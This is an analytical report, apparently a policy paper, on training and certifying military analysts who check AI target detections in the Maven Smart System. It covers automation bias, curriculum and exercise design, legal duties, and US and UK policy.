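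This outcome may be due to improvements in the software and its display, which were changing at the same time, rather than to training on the job with the real tool. Manson also says that the tool remained unreliable for years afterwards. The episode does at least show that operators who receive a poor tool without help may stop using it, which no general lesson about automation bias would have prevented.

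### What it would cost

Not everyone who uses Maven needs this training. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* quotes a member of V Corps, a US Army headquarters, who says the aim is not "to make every Soldier an AI expert" but to build systems that fit how the unit fights. That aim is sensible for the many people who use Maven to file reports or look at a map, but less convincing for the analysts who decide whether a box contains a launcher, because a simple screen can make a doubtful label easier to accept. An analyst also doesn't need to become an AI expert to learn that a detector confuses timber trucks with launchers.

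The total training time depends heavily on who takes part. A 20-hour general course like the one the doctors took would use two million hours if all of Maven's 100,000 users attended. As a rough comparison, suppose 5,000 of them check detections, which is only a guess. If each spent a day practising on the tool and two hours after each of four updates a year, that would be 16 hours a person, or 80,000 hours in the first year. Preparing the practice images would probably be a larger expense than the trainees' time, because someone has to collect images from each area, confirm what they contain and replace them as the enemy's equipment changes. Small units may not have the staff for this and would need a larger headquarters to do it for them.

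Putting the information on the screen might be cheaper than teaching it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI each worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in standard tests, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for its answer to each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher on average, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

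All the doctors in this trial had already received general AI training, so the result supports the view that information about the particular tool and case is useful in addition to a general course. It also suggests that operators could get some of this information without more training. The trial cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the coloured lights, but the lights probably had more effect, because a single accuracy figure cannot show which three answers are wrong.

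A targeting tool could have similar lights, but they would have limits. Three detectors searching the same foggy image may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the wrong label more convincing. The lights also would not help when the tool misses a launcher, because they appear only beside the boxes it draws. Operators would still have to practise with that system to learn when the lights are wrong. Where the lights work, they could reduce how much an operator has to remember, so a unit should try them before it adds another week of training.

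It is therefore reasonable to conclude that operators need system-specific training if their judgement of a detection may be the last check on the object, at least until someone shows that a better display or practice on another tool works as well. The conclusion is too strong to apply to everyone who uses the software.

### What a combined approach would claim

General and system-specific training can be combined. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, argue for teaching operators about both the particular system's capabilities and limits and their own habits of trust. They point out that people often take more risks with technology they believe is safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. They think people who know about this tendency can correct for it, and they want operators to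 train continuously and undergo regular evaluation, as aircrew do. Christianson and Herdt were serving US military officers with long experience of aviation, but the paper's evidence comes mostly from road safety, so it offers only indirect support for a course on trust in target detection.

In a combined approach, neither kind of training would have to be enough by itself. General education would teach operators what to ask about any AI tool, how to interpret the figures they get in reply and how their own trust tends to change over time. System-specific practice would answer those questions for their own tool, in the version, settings and terrain they will work with, and let them learn from mistakes before mistakes had real consequences. General education would also have to prepare operators for failures that testing had not found. After an update, operators who already knew why detectors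 fail should need less time to learn the new weak spots.

Most of this is a prediction, because no published experiment appears to have given soldiers general education, system-specific practice or both, and then tested them on the same detector. A proper test would need those three groups and a fourth with neither. All four would first use the version of the detector covered in the practice, then an updated version that fails in different places. If operators need both kinds of training, practice should help most on the first version, and the group with both should have the smallest drop in performance after the update.

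Such a test would have to be fairly large. If 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other accepted a wrong label, researchers who showed each person only one wrong label would need about 200 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each person saw several. If people with only general education did as well on the updated version as those who had also practised on the old one, an army that updates its detectors every 90 days would have a strong reason to spend its money on the general course.

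## What a curriculum should cover

An analyst who checks detections needs some general AI education and a lot of practice on one tool. Hawley and colleagues advise instructors to list what trainees must be able to do in the job, break each task down until they reach skills the trainees already have, and then build situations in which trainees practise each skill, simplest first. For an analyst, this gives roughly the following order.

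| Part of the course | Best available support |
|---|---|
| 1. Identifying objects without the aid | Experiments for the skill, expert advice for teaching it first |
| 2. Knowing where the tool works and fails | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 3. Reading labels, scores, thresholds and empty screens | A few experiments, mostly on scores |
| 4. Checking against independent sources | Accident history |
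| 5. Practising with the tool's mistakes | Experiments for some kinds of mistake, expert advice for decoys and new terrain |
| 6. Disagreeing under time pressure and in crews | Accident history and airline practice |
| 7. Distinction and precaution | Law for the duty, expert advice for how to teach it |
| 8. Reporting errors | Experience in exercises and expert advice |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence or published tested pass marks for this work. The marks suggested here are starting points that a unit would have to adjust.

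### Identifying objects without the aid

Trainees begin by identifying objects with the detector's boxes hidden. The instructor gives them 100 images whose contents the unit has confirmed, including some of look-alikes such as timber trucks and a few too blurred to identify. For each object, they record what it is, whose it is if the evidence allows, and whether they are sure. To pass, a trainee should score within five points of the unit's qualified analysts on the same images and be right clearly more often when sure than when unsure. The instructor keeps the score because it will later help explain how the trainee uses the tool.

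Skilled radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than beginners did, which is a good reason to teach operators to identify targets themselves. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing people an AI's confidence in each prediction helped them judge when to trust it. But whether their decisions improve may depend on whether they know something the AI does not, which is another reason for this training.

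The case for teaching unaided identification first is weaker. Hawley and colleagues suspect that air-defence operators should start on less automated equipment, because software that filters information can hide the cues beginners would learn from, but they treat the question as open. The Berlin students all practised by hand before they used the aid, so their results cannot show whether the order matters.

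### Knowing where the tool works

An analyst needs to know which images the detector learned from and how it did in tests. Chapa, a US Air Force pilot, compares AI tools with flight instruments in *Trust and Tech* (2021). In Chapa's example, ice blocks the tube that feeds the airspeed indicator, so the needle stops responding to speed but still moves when the aircraft climbs or descends. Pilots who have never learned how the instrument works may not notice the fault, or may respond to it wrongly. For a detector, the resolution of the training images matters as well as the terrain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a classifier trained on sharp images may do badly if only coarse ones are available in combat.

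Experiments give this part of the course some support. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), people looked for traffic lights in noisy images with the help of a real detector. A lesson beforehand on the kinds of image in which they should use or ignore the detector's answer raised their accuracy by 5.2 percent compared with no lesson. A similar lesson had no effect on people who answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. In earlier work by members of the same group, participants had to describe an AI's weak spots for themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed better than the rest, so an instructor should check what trainees have concluded from the examples.

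Teaching people about a language model's errors did not raise the combined accuracy of people and model on multiple-choice questions. A likely reason is that people can know a tool is unreliable and still be unable to answer without it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore measured whether people could predict when the model would fail, and found that teaching improved those predictions.

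Stringham and colleagues also propose two measures for deciding which weaknesses are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the tool's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Suppose a unit has checked 1,000 boxes and found 200 wrong. Of 60 boxes near timber yards, 40 were wrong, so this pattern has a coverage of 40/200, or 20 percent, and an error ratio of 40/20, or 2. Of 500 boxes in woods, 150 were wrong, so that pattern has a higher coverage of 150/200, or 75 percent, but an error ratio of only 150/350, or 0.43.

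A warning to distrust boxes near timber yards is precise but misses most errors. A broader warning to distrust boxes in woods covers most errors, but more than two thirds of the boxes it flags are correct. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, at which the tool is wrong one time in three, and accept that a lower cut-off may suit high-stakes work. A unit could also look for a narrower pattern within the broad one, such as woods under snow.

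In one exercise, trainees study the tool's test record, then look at 40 new images without the tool's boxes and predict whether the tool will get each one right. If the tool is right on 30, a trainee who always predicts success will score 30 out of 40 without having learned anything. The pass mark should therefore count failures separately. For instance, trainees might have to predict at least 7 of the 10 failures and wrongly predict failure on no more than 6 of the 30 successes.

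### Reading labels, scores and empty screens

Trainees should next learn to say what the screen does and does not establish. The instructor runs the detector on the same 50 images at two threshold settings. At each setting, trainees estimate what share of the boxes are right and what share of the targets have no box, before seeing the answers. They pass if their estimates are within ten percentage points of the correct figures and move in the right direction when the threshold changes. Given an image with no boxes, they should also be able to name the area most worth searching, based on what they know of the tool.

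Operators need a separate drill on confidence scores. A unit could borrow the format of one experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), in which participants practised on ten pictures of cities with an AI's help. They learned whether the AI's stated confidence was too high, too low or about right, saw whether each answer was correct, and received an overall accuracy figure at the end. A targeting version should include several labels that are wrong despite a very high score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers produce such labels, and that developers generally lack tools to tell operators when an output is more likely to be wrong.

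There is less evidence for teaching error rates than for practice with mistakes. Telling the Canadian sonar participants the false-alarm rate did not make them more accurate, so trainees who can recite the figures still have to show that they use them.

### Finding independent evidence

Trainees then learn to check whether a second piece of evidence could be wrong for the same reason as the first. The instructor hands out a set of cards for each of ten targets. One set might contain the detector's label, a label from another model that searched the same image, a radar image, an intercepted signal from two hours earlier, and a report by a colleague who had seen only the detector's box. Trainees have a minute to sort the cards into independent and dependent evidence and choose one further check. A trainee who counts two readings of the same image as confirmation has to repeat the exercise,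 regardless of their score on the rest.

The main support for teaching operators to spot double counting is the loss of the British Tornado. The missing IFF reply looked like separate evidence, but Patriot's criteria already included it. No experiment seems to have tested whether people can learn to do this. The need for this training may be growing, however. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect officers to check less for themselves if they believe the platform "already cross-checks everything".

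### Practising with the tool's mistakes

Once trainees know the tool's record and can read its output, they use it on images where it fails in different ways: it misses a launcher, puts a box around a timber truck, or detects a gun but labels it a launcher. The instructor should score each kind of failure separately, because practice with one kind did not protect the Berlin students against another.

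Decoys need different handling, because an inflatable launcher may fool the analyst as well as the detector. The right response may be to say that the image is inconclusive and request thermal or radar imagery. Trainees should pass for making that request and fail for guessing, even if the guess is right. The exercises should also include some real launchers, or trainees will learn to call every launcher a decoy.

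To prepare trainees for unfamiliar terrain, the instructor switches without warning to images from a region where nobody has tested the detector. Trainees pass if they say the detector's test record no longer applies and start searching more widely across ground the detector has not marked. Experts recommend such surprises, and the Defense Science Board asked for "unbriefed surprises" in Patriot training, but the experiments on missed alarms and wrong diagnoses did not include decoys or a change of scene.

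Hawley and colleagues estimate that a surprise scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it. Instructors therefore need enough scenarios to keep changing them.

### Two trainees who both score 80

Suppose two trainees each make 100 identifications, choosing between military and civilian, with an aid that is right 80 times. Trainee A always follows the aid, while Trainee B overrules it 32 times. Because there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always gives the right one.

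| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid when it was right | 80 | 64 |
| Rejected the aid when it was right | 0 | 16 |
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Rejected the aid when it was wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Correct identifications | 80 | 80 |

A and B are equally accurate, but they make different mistakes. A accepted all 80 of the aid's right answers and all 20 of its wrong ones, so A has to learn to overrule the aid when it is wrong. B accepted only 4 of the wrong answers but also rejected 16 of the right ones, so B has to learn to accept the aid's right answers.

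Neither operator needs a general instruction to trust the aid more or less. B's results are what we would expect from someone who is right 80 percent of the time unaided and never looks at the aid. If B always followed it instead, the score would still be 80. Suppose, though, that 20 of B's 32 disagreements with the aid were in open desert, where the aid was right 14 times, and the other 12 were in woods, where it was right twice. By following the aid in the desert and overruling it in the woods, B would add 14 and 10 correct answers to the 64 that B and the aid both got right, for a score of 88. If A is as accurate as B without the aid, A can also reach 88 by continuing to follow the aid in the desert and starting to overrule it in the woods.

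The wrong remedy would be useless for A and harmful for B. Training A to trust the aid more would change nothing, because A already follows it every time. If a lecture on automation bias made B suspicious enough to reject all 20 wrong answers but also 40 right ones, B's score would fall to 60.

The instructor still needs to find out why each trainee behaves this way. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their opinion of an AI, distinguishes three problems that can look alike. Feedback may leave a person's belief about the AI unchanged, change it too little, or change the belief but not the person's behavior. The instructor can ask A how often the aid is right. If A says 98 percent, A needs to see the results. If A says 80 percent and can name the woods as the weak spot, something else is causing the behavior, perhaps too little time or poor unaided skill, which the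 score from the first part of the course would reveal.

Smith and colleagues scored the two kinds of error separately in their sonar study, and researchers in other fields do the same. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. They generally judged the flawed drafts less accurately than the sound ones, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

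One lesson is not enough to pass or fail anyone on these measures. B followed 4 wrong answers out of 20, but B's true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 percent, so the instructor should combine results from several lessons. At least one lesson should use images on which the aid is less accurate, since Benk and Sokol describe varying the tool's trustworthiness as the typical way to test whether trust is appropriate.

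The instructor should also count how many civilian vehicles each trainee called military. These errors put civilians on a target list, but the table doesn't separate them from errors that spare enemy trucks, and twenty of either kind earn the same score.

### Disagreeing under time pressure and in crews

Once trainees are individually competent, they practise as a crew. In one possible exercise, three trainees play the analyst, the field artillery intelligence officer and the commander, and work through 12 detections at 72 seconds each, which takes about a quarter of an hour. In four cases, one trainee has information that contradicts the detection, such as a radio message about an aid convoy. In another four, the detection is correct but one trainee wrongly doubts it. In the last four, nobody can determine in time whether the detection is correct.

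The crew must decide beforehand what to do when time runs out. If a launcher is not about to fire, the crew can hold the target back and mark it unresolved. An air-defence crew facing what may be an incoming missile might not have that choice, so the commander has to set the rule. A crew passes if everyone with contrary information speaks up, the crew withdraws every rejected box before the simulated strike, and it still forwards at least three of the four sound targets. Without the last condition, a crew could pass by objecting to everything.

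The evidence for training crews together comes mainly from accidents. The crew of the USS Gettysburg did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and the Navy's research after the Vincennes incident led it to recommend training whole teams. Hawley and colleagues suggest borrowing from Crew Resource Management, the airline training that teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment they have. They add that leaders are central to forming a crew, so the instructor should grade the commander on whether he or she asks for objections. No one seems to have published an experiment testing this with a crew using a target detector.

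### The operator's legal duties

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires armed forces to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military objectives. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. When in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that the duty to distinguish binds it.

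Analysts seldom decide whether to attack, but the people who do may depend on the analysts' checks. A curriculum should therefore teach analysts to report both what the evidence establishes and what nobody has verified. A system output such as "Launcher, 94 percent" does not show whose launcher it is, and a vehicle correctly labelled as a military truck may now belong to an aid agency.

Precaution also depends on knowing what the detector was not trained to find. If it was trained only to find launchers, the absence of other boxes around a launcher is no evidence that the surrounding houses are empty. In a related example from Chapa, a commander uses a machine-learning system to tell civilian traffic from military traffic. The system has no direct connection to any weapon, but a fault could still mislead the commander about where civilians are.

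In the exercise, each trainee prepares ten target files. In some, the label is correct but the object may not be a lawful target. In two others, new information arrives after approval, for example that a bus has stopped beside a targeted launcher. Trainees pass if they mark every unverified fact as unverified and report the new information in time for the commander to stop the attack. A trainee who forwards even one file that presents a guess as fact should repeat the exercise, however good the other files are. A military lawyer should help write and grade the cases.

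The duty comes from law, but the way of teaching it is based only on expert judgement. Software might help, and *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) proposes modules that would give operators legal and ethical guidance in real time. The modules would add another AI output for operators to check, and operators would need to practise with the modules' mistakes too.

### Reporting errors

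A useful error report lists the image, the software version, the tool's label and score, the conditions, what the object turned out to be, and how this was confirmed. Trainees write reports on five errors from earlier lessons, including one in which the tool was right and the trainee was wrong. They pass if they recognise their own mistake and a colleague can find and reproduce each case from the report alone.

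Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises gave developers feedback, and Christianson and colleagues want operators' feedback to reach the developers of any military AI system. Hawley and colleagues point to organisations such as air traffic control centres, which study near misses as signs that something is wrong with the system. Analysts should therefore report the system's wrong identifications whether or not they caught them in time.

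*AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* suggests a quicker method, in which operators rate the reliability of the AI's decisions as they work. This would produce plenty of ratings, but someone like Trainee B would mark many right answers as wrong, and retraining a detector on such ratings could make it worse. The form should therefore separate confirmed errors from suspected ones.

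### Designing the exercises

Making the aid fail more often in training than in service lets instructors measure more precisely how often a trainee follows its wrong answers. If the aid is wrong on 5 of 100 images, following one wrong answer changes the trainee's rate by 20 percentage points. If it is wrong on 20, the change is only 5 points. But participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues used their tool less when they saw more errors, and Hawley and colleagues cite research in which aids that were right less than 75 percent of the time were worse than no aid. A trainee who drilled with an aid that was wrong half the time would have good reason to stop using it.

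An error rate of 20 to 25 percent seems a reasonable compromise for drills, if trainees know it is artificial. A session at the real error rate should follow. Where possible, the drills should use errors the detector has made, because randomly planted errors have no pattern to learn.

A curriculum also has to set how often targets appear in practice images. Someone who has practised only on images full of launchers will accept the system's boxes too readily in a quiet sector, where most boxes are wrong. But if practice matches the quiet sector, trainees will spend hours looking at empty ground and see hardly any targets. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Airport baggage screening has the same problem, and airports respond with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A unit could similarly teach with image sets that contain many targets,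 then test at the real rate by hiding test images in ordinary shifts.

Hawley and colleagues recommend immediate feedback during drills, followed by a chance to practise whatever went badly. The instructor should also check how the trainee reached the answer, since a trainee who accepted a correct label without checking it was right only by luck. In tests, feedback should wait until the end, partly because analysts on duty seldom learn the answer at once. *The Belief Update Gate* lists the anchoring effect of early feedback among the possible explanations for its results, so it would be wise to mix correct and incorrect labels from the first session. Starting with ten correct labels in a row could give trainees an impression of reliability that later errors do not fully correct.

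A course built around failures can also teach trainees to distrust everything. Chapa describes the opposite problem in pilots learning to fly in cloud, who feel from their inner ear that the aircraft is turning and have to believe the instrument showing that the wings are level. Trainee analysts need the same experience. The instructor can choose images in which most people overlook a launcher under netting but the detector finds it, let the trainees search unaided, and then show them the detector's box. Counting wrongly rejected labels as errors, as in the lesson with A and B, also penalizes indiscriminate suspicion.

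### Published courses and proposals

Published proposals range from general education to practice with a particular platform. Chapa recommended in 2021 that the Pentagon buy licences for online AI courses that technology companies already used, and use them while it developed its own. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate* is a more demanding general course, with some laboratory work and no programming. It teaches officers and civilians the basics of AI to inform decisions about buying and applying it. Neither the certificate nor the online courses cover a particular detector.

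Christianson and colleagues also propose bringing an AI system into training and exercises gradually before certifying it for full use, so that operators become familiar with it and problems come to light. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that commanders need training too. They think commanders and operators should learn how to trust a model's inputs, process and outputs, and that commanders should understand AI well enough to challenge it. They consider changes to military organisation even more important. That fits the crew exercise, in which a well-trained analyst achieves little if the commander does not listen.

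These are expert opinions, and little evidence supports them, partly because of what armed forces have chosen to study. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust between people and machines. Most tried to build trustworthy features into the technology instead.

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a course that Carnegie Mellon University ran for the US Navy as part of a robotics programme. Two groups of 13 trainees, some recruited from community colleges, took six modules in which they operated simulated AI tools, looked for failures and learned how training data affects results. Their scores rose on quizzes about the modules but not on a general test of AI literacy.

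In a competition after the second course, trainees and a few intelligence specialists answered questions set in naval situations, such as why a model that predicts landing-gear failures might learn badly from vague repair reports. They also photographed and labelled objects to train a detector. Detector quality correlated more strongly with scores on the situational questions (0.61) than with scores on the general test (0.43). Scores on the situational questions also better predicted the quality of competitors' written explanations, though not of the image collections they assembled in another task. Only ten people had all the scores, so these figures are rough, but they support testing analysts on cases rather than definitions.

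Training a small detector might also be a good lesson. Trainees who build one from desert pictures and then try it on snowy ones will see distribution shift happen. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), which is about schools, recommends having students build models for a similar reason, and recommends making calibrated trust an explicit goal of teaching. It also warns that familiarity with AI can increase over-reliance when it comes without a deeper understanding.

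The most detailed plan for Maven itself is the *Maven Smart System (MSS) Training Program* (2026), written in the name of USAREUR-AF, the US Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa. It is marked as a draft and unofficial, so it shows what someone has proposed, not what soldiers now learn. Under the plan, everyone would take a one-day, eight-hour course on logging in, filtering tables, making charts and similar tasks. Half an hour would cover asking the AI questions and understanding the limits of its output. Trainees would practise on invented data and finish with six practical tasks, which they would fail automatically only for mishandling classification markings or exports.

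That is a sensible day of training for someone who files reports through Maven. For an analyst who checks detections, it would touch on the second and third parts of the curriculum and omit most of the rest. The plan also has three-day courses for intelligence and artillery staff, which require 11 days of earlier courses, mostly spent on building data products. Separate syllabuses set the content of the three-day courses and may include checking detections. If they don't, an analyst could spend 14 days learning Maven without having to catch a wrong label.

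## How armed forces require, qualify and organise operator training

Published American rules on AI probably allow an analyst to check Maven's detections after 14 days of training that never required them to catch a wrong label. The rules that clearly cover such tools are mostly pledges, and those the Pentagon must follow apply mainly to weapons.

### Laws and pledges

The law of war requires armed forces to verify targets whatever tool their analysts use, but it does not prescribe a training course, test or number of hours. A commander who relied on analysts with no training on their detector might struggle to show having done everything feasible to verify a target. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

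Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use to understand the system well enough to make sound judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The United States launched the declaration in February 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by that November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Nearly 60 had done so by October 2024, according to the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues.

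That covers a Maven analyst and the commander who acts on the analyst's work. But the declaration is not legally binding, and each state can decide how much training is enough.

The UN talks in Geneva cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A draft text from May 2025 would have states take measures to detect and reduce automation bias. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to write them, but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Even binding rules might not apply to Maven, because a person still decides whether to attack what it finds.

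### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The armed forces must follow it, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress because it is internal policy. Each service has to certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The services must also review their training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive sets no training hours, pass mark or interval between reviews.

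It is unclear whether any of this applies to Maven. The directive exempts unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets or point them out to an operator, as long as the operator chooses which to engage. A detector built into an armed drone's controls is therefore covered, but the same detector may not be if it searches satellite images at a headquarters, even if staff there pass its detections to the drone's crew.

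Maven makes this distinction even less clear, because a user can move from a detection to a strike order on one screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition. If a new definition is needed, the current one does not clearly cover that software.

The directive requires tests to confirm that AI in a weapon is robust and that developers can quickly reprogram it on new data. The services must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. But the directive has no matching requirement for operators, so a service could retrain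 a detector, test it again and return it to operators certified only on the old version.

This may change soon. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement seems to have been published by early December. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less room for judgement. Each of these changes would also affect training, because instructors need test results to know what to teach and operators need time to learn it.

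*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would turn the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. The repository could give instructors real mistakes to teach from.

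Under the bill, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds. The House committee's version of the bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Congress did add AI to mandatory training in the defence act for 2026, but that was cybersecurity training, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

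### British policy

British policy addresses decision support much more clearly. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) gives decision-support tools as an example of what it covers, along with software that detects, recognises and identifies objects in surveillance data. In each major defence organisation, a nominated person is responsible for ensuring that everyone who works with AI is suitably qualified and experienced for their role and the kind of AI involved. A general course alone would probably not meet that standard for an analyst who checks detections.

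The policy distinguishes requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). The nominated person must work with a senior officer for responsible AI to ensure that training meets the organisation's needs. Staff should combine the ministry's basic online AI training with training for their own role. Where AI gives an operator advice, the organisation should identify other sources of information and where they come from. This would help analysts avoid counting the same evidence twice.

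A cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the tools needed to carry it out are still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that by 2025 every major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. These appointments make someone accountable for the training, but they don't show how many analysts have passed a test on the detector they use.

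### What forces teach now

Little public information is available about actual courses, even for Maven. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access and training in August 2025 and held a Maven training summit a year later, when about 5,500 Marines were using the system monthly. The Corps is encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead its adoption of Maven. It keeps its training materials on Intelink, a restricted government network, and plans to publish further guidance. The public announcements seem to include no information on how long the training lasts or whether Marines must pass a test. The draft plan for the Army in Europe is more detailed but unofficial.

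In March the deputy defense secretary told the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme by the end of September, Harper reports. This could help training, because formal programmes usually have a settled budget and a plan for training users. But the Pentagon has been adding users quickly, and having an account does not mean a user can check a detection.

Other American training covers parts of the job. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency introduced a responsible-AI course in 2024 for people who develop or use AI, though its hours and pass mark do not seem to be public. The Army created a career field for AI and machine-learning officers in December 2025. These officers will build and maintain AI systems, so few of them are likely to spend most of their time checking the boxes a detector draws on images. They could still help analysts a great deal by testing each new version of a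 detector in the unit's own area.

The Joint Targeting School in Virginia teaches people from all the services how to develop targets. A graduate should know what evidence a target file needs, but may not know which objects a particular detector gets wrong. Public information does not show how much time the school spends on AI detections.

Even less is known about training elsewhere. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 but does not appear to have published a qualification standard for the people who check its output. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data was being used to train targeting models in the Delta system. Ukrainian instructors have plenty of recent examples to teach from, but their lessons may go out of date quickly if developers keep retraining the models.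 There seems to be no public syllabus showing how they handle this, and Israel does not appear to have published one for its targeting tools either.

The available reports on China cover deceiving an enemy's targeting more than training operators. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert. Decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real equipment, and one side reportedly lost about half its force. The accounts are hard to verify, but they are a reason to include decoys in operator training before facing an army that has practised using them.

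### Qualifying an operator and keeping the qualification current

The directive allows one-time certification, which makes sense for a tool that stays the same. But analysts who check detections need a qualification that lapses when the tool or the conditions change. It could start with a test, followed by supervised work and regular refreshers.

The first test needs enough wrong labels to distinguish a good analyst from a poor one. Suppose a good analyst follows one wrong label in ten and a poor one follows three in ten. If the test has 10 wrong labels and candidates may follow at most 2, the poor analyst will pass 38 percent of the time. With 40 wrong labels and a limit of 8, the poor analyst passes only 11 percent of the time and the good one more than 98 percent. If one label in five is wrong, this longer test needs 200 images and takes four hours at 72 seconds per image. Four hours is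 a modest amount of time to spend testing someone who may be the last person to look at the object.

After the test, the new analyst works on live images under supervision. A qualified colleague rechecks every box the new analyst accepts before it goes further, along with a sample of rejected boxes and images with no boxes. The colleague should judge each image before seeing the new analyst's answer, which could otherwise influence the second check just as the detector's label influenced the first.

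Nobody appears to have measured how often analysts need refreshers. The Berlin experiments followed students for a week at most. A unit could start with a refresher every three months, to match the 90-day update cycle at XVIII Airborne Corps, and adjust the interval based on how many hidden test images its analysts get wrong.

Under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. A unit could use much the same list to decide when to retest its operators.

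| What has changed | What the unit could retest |
|---|---|
| The model or its alert threshold | Images on which the old and new versions give different results |
| The theatre or season | Confirmed images from the new area or weather |
| The kinds of target | Unaided identification of the new targets, then work with the detector |
| The enemy's camouflage or decoys | Recent examples, including some that no image can settle |
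| The analyst has been away for months | The full first test |

An analyst who fails a retest could go back to supervised work. If most of the unit fails, the problem may be the new version, and the unit should keep the old one running while it investigates. If the new version fixes a serious fault and has to go into service at once, the commander can instead have a second person check every detection until enough analysts have passed.

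The US military already certifies people for some targeting work, including measuring a target's exact coordinates and estimating likely harm to civilians. This is a good precedent for certifying AI operators, because it shows that armed forces will bar untested people from tasks where a small mistake can kill the wrong people. An examiner can check a candidate's coordinates against a surveyed point, and can check target identifications against images whose contents the unit has confirmed.

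Coordinate certificates are a weaker guide to how long a certificate for checking AI labels should last, because a detector's mistakes depend on the software version, unlike a building's position. Someone with a coordinate certificate can also give precise coordinates for a timber truck that the AI has mislabelled as a military target, so units should not treat existing targeting certificates as proof that a person can check AI labels.

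### Commanders and frequent postings

A commander needs to know where the detector is untested, what threshold it uses and how many qualified analysts are on shift, but doesn't need to match an analyst's score on 200 images. An examiner could give the commander a target file from an untested area and see whether they ask for more evidence. Commanders who move to a new theatre should retake the test, as their analysts do.

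Good judgement sometimes means not intervening in what the machine is doing. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of an F/A-18 launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick and watch closely, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can. Kahn argues that having a human operator does not by itself make a machine safe, but that armed forces can shape how people use it through testing, doctrine and training. In target identification, a commander who demanded a full manual search of every image could overload the analysts and leave them less time to check doubtful detections.

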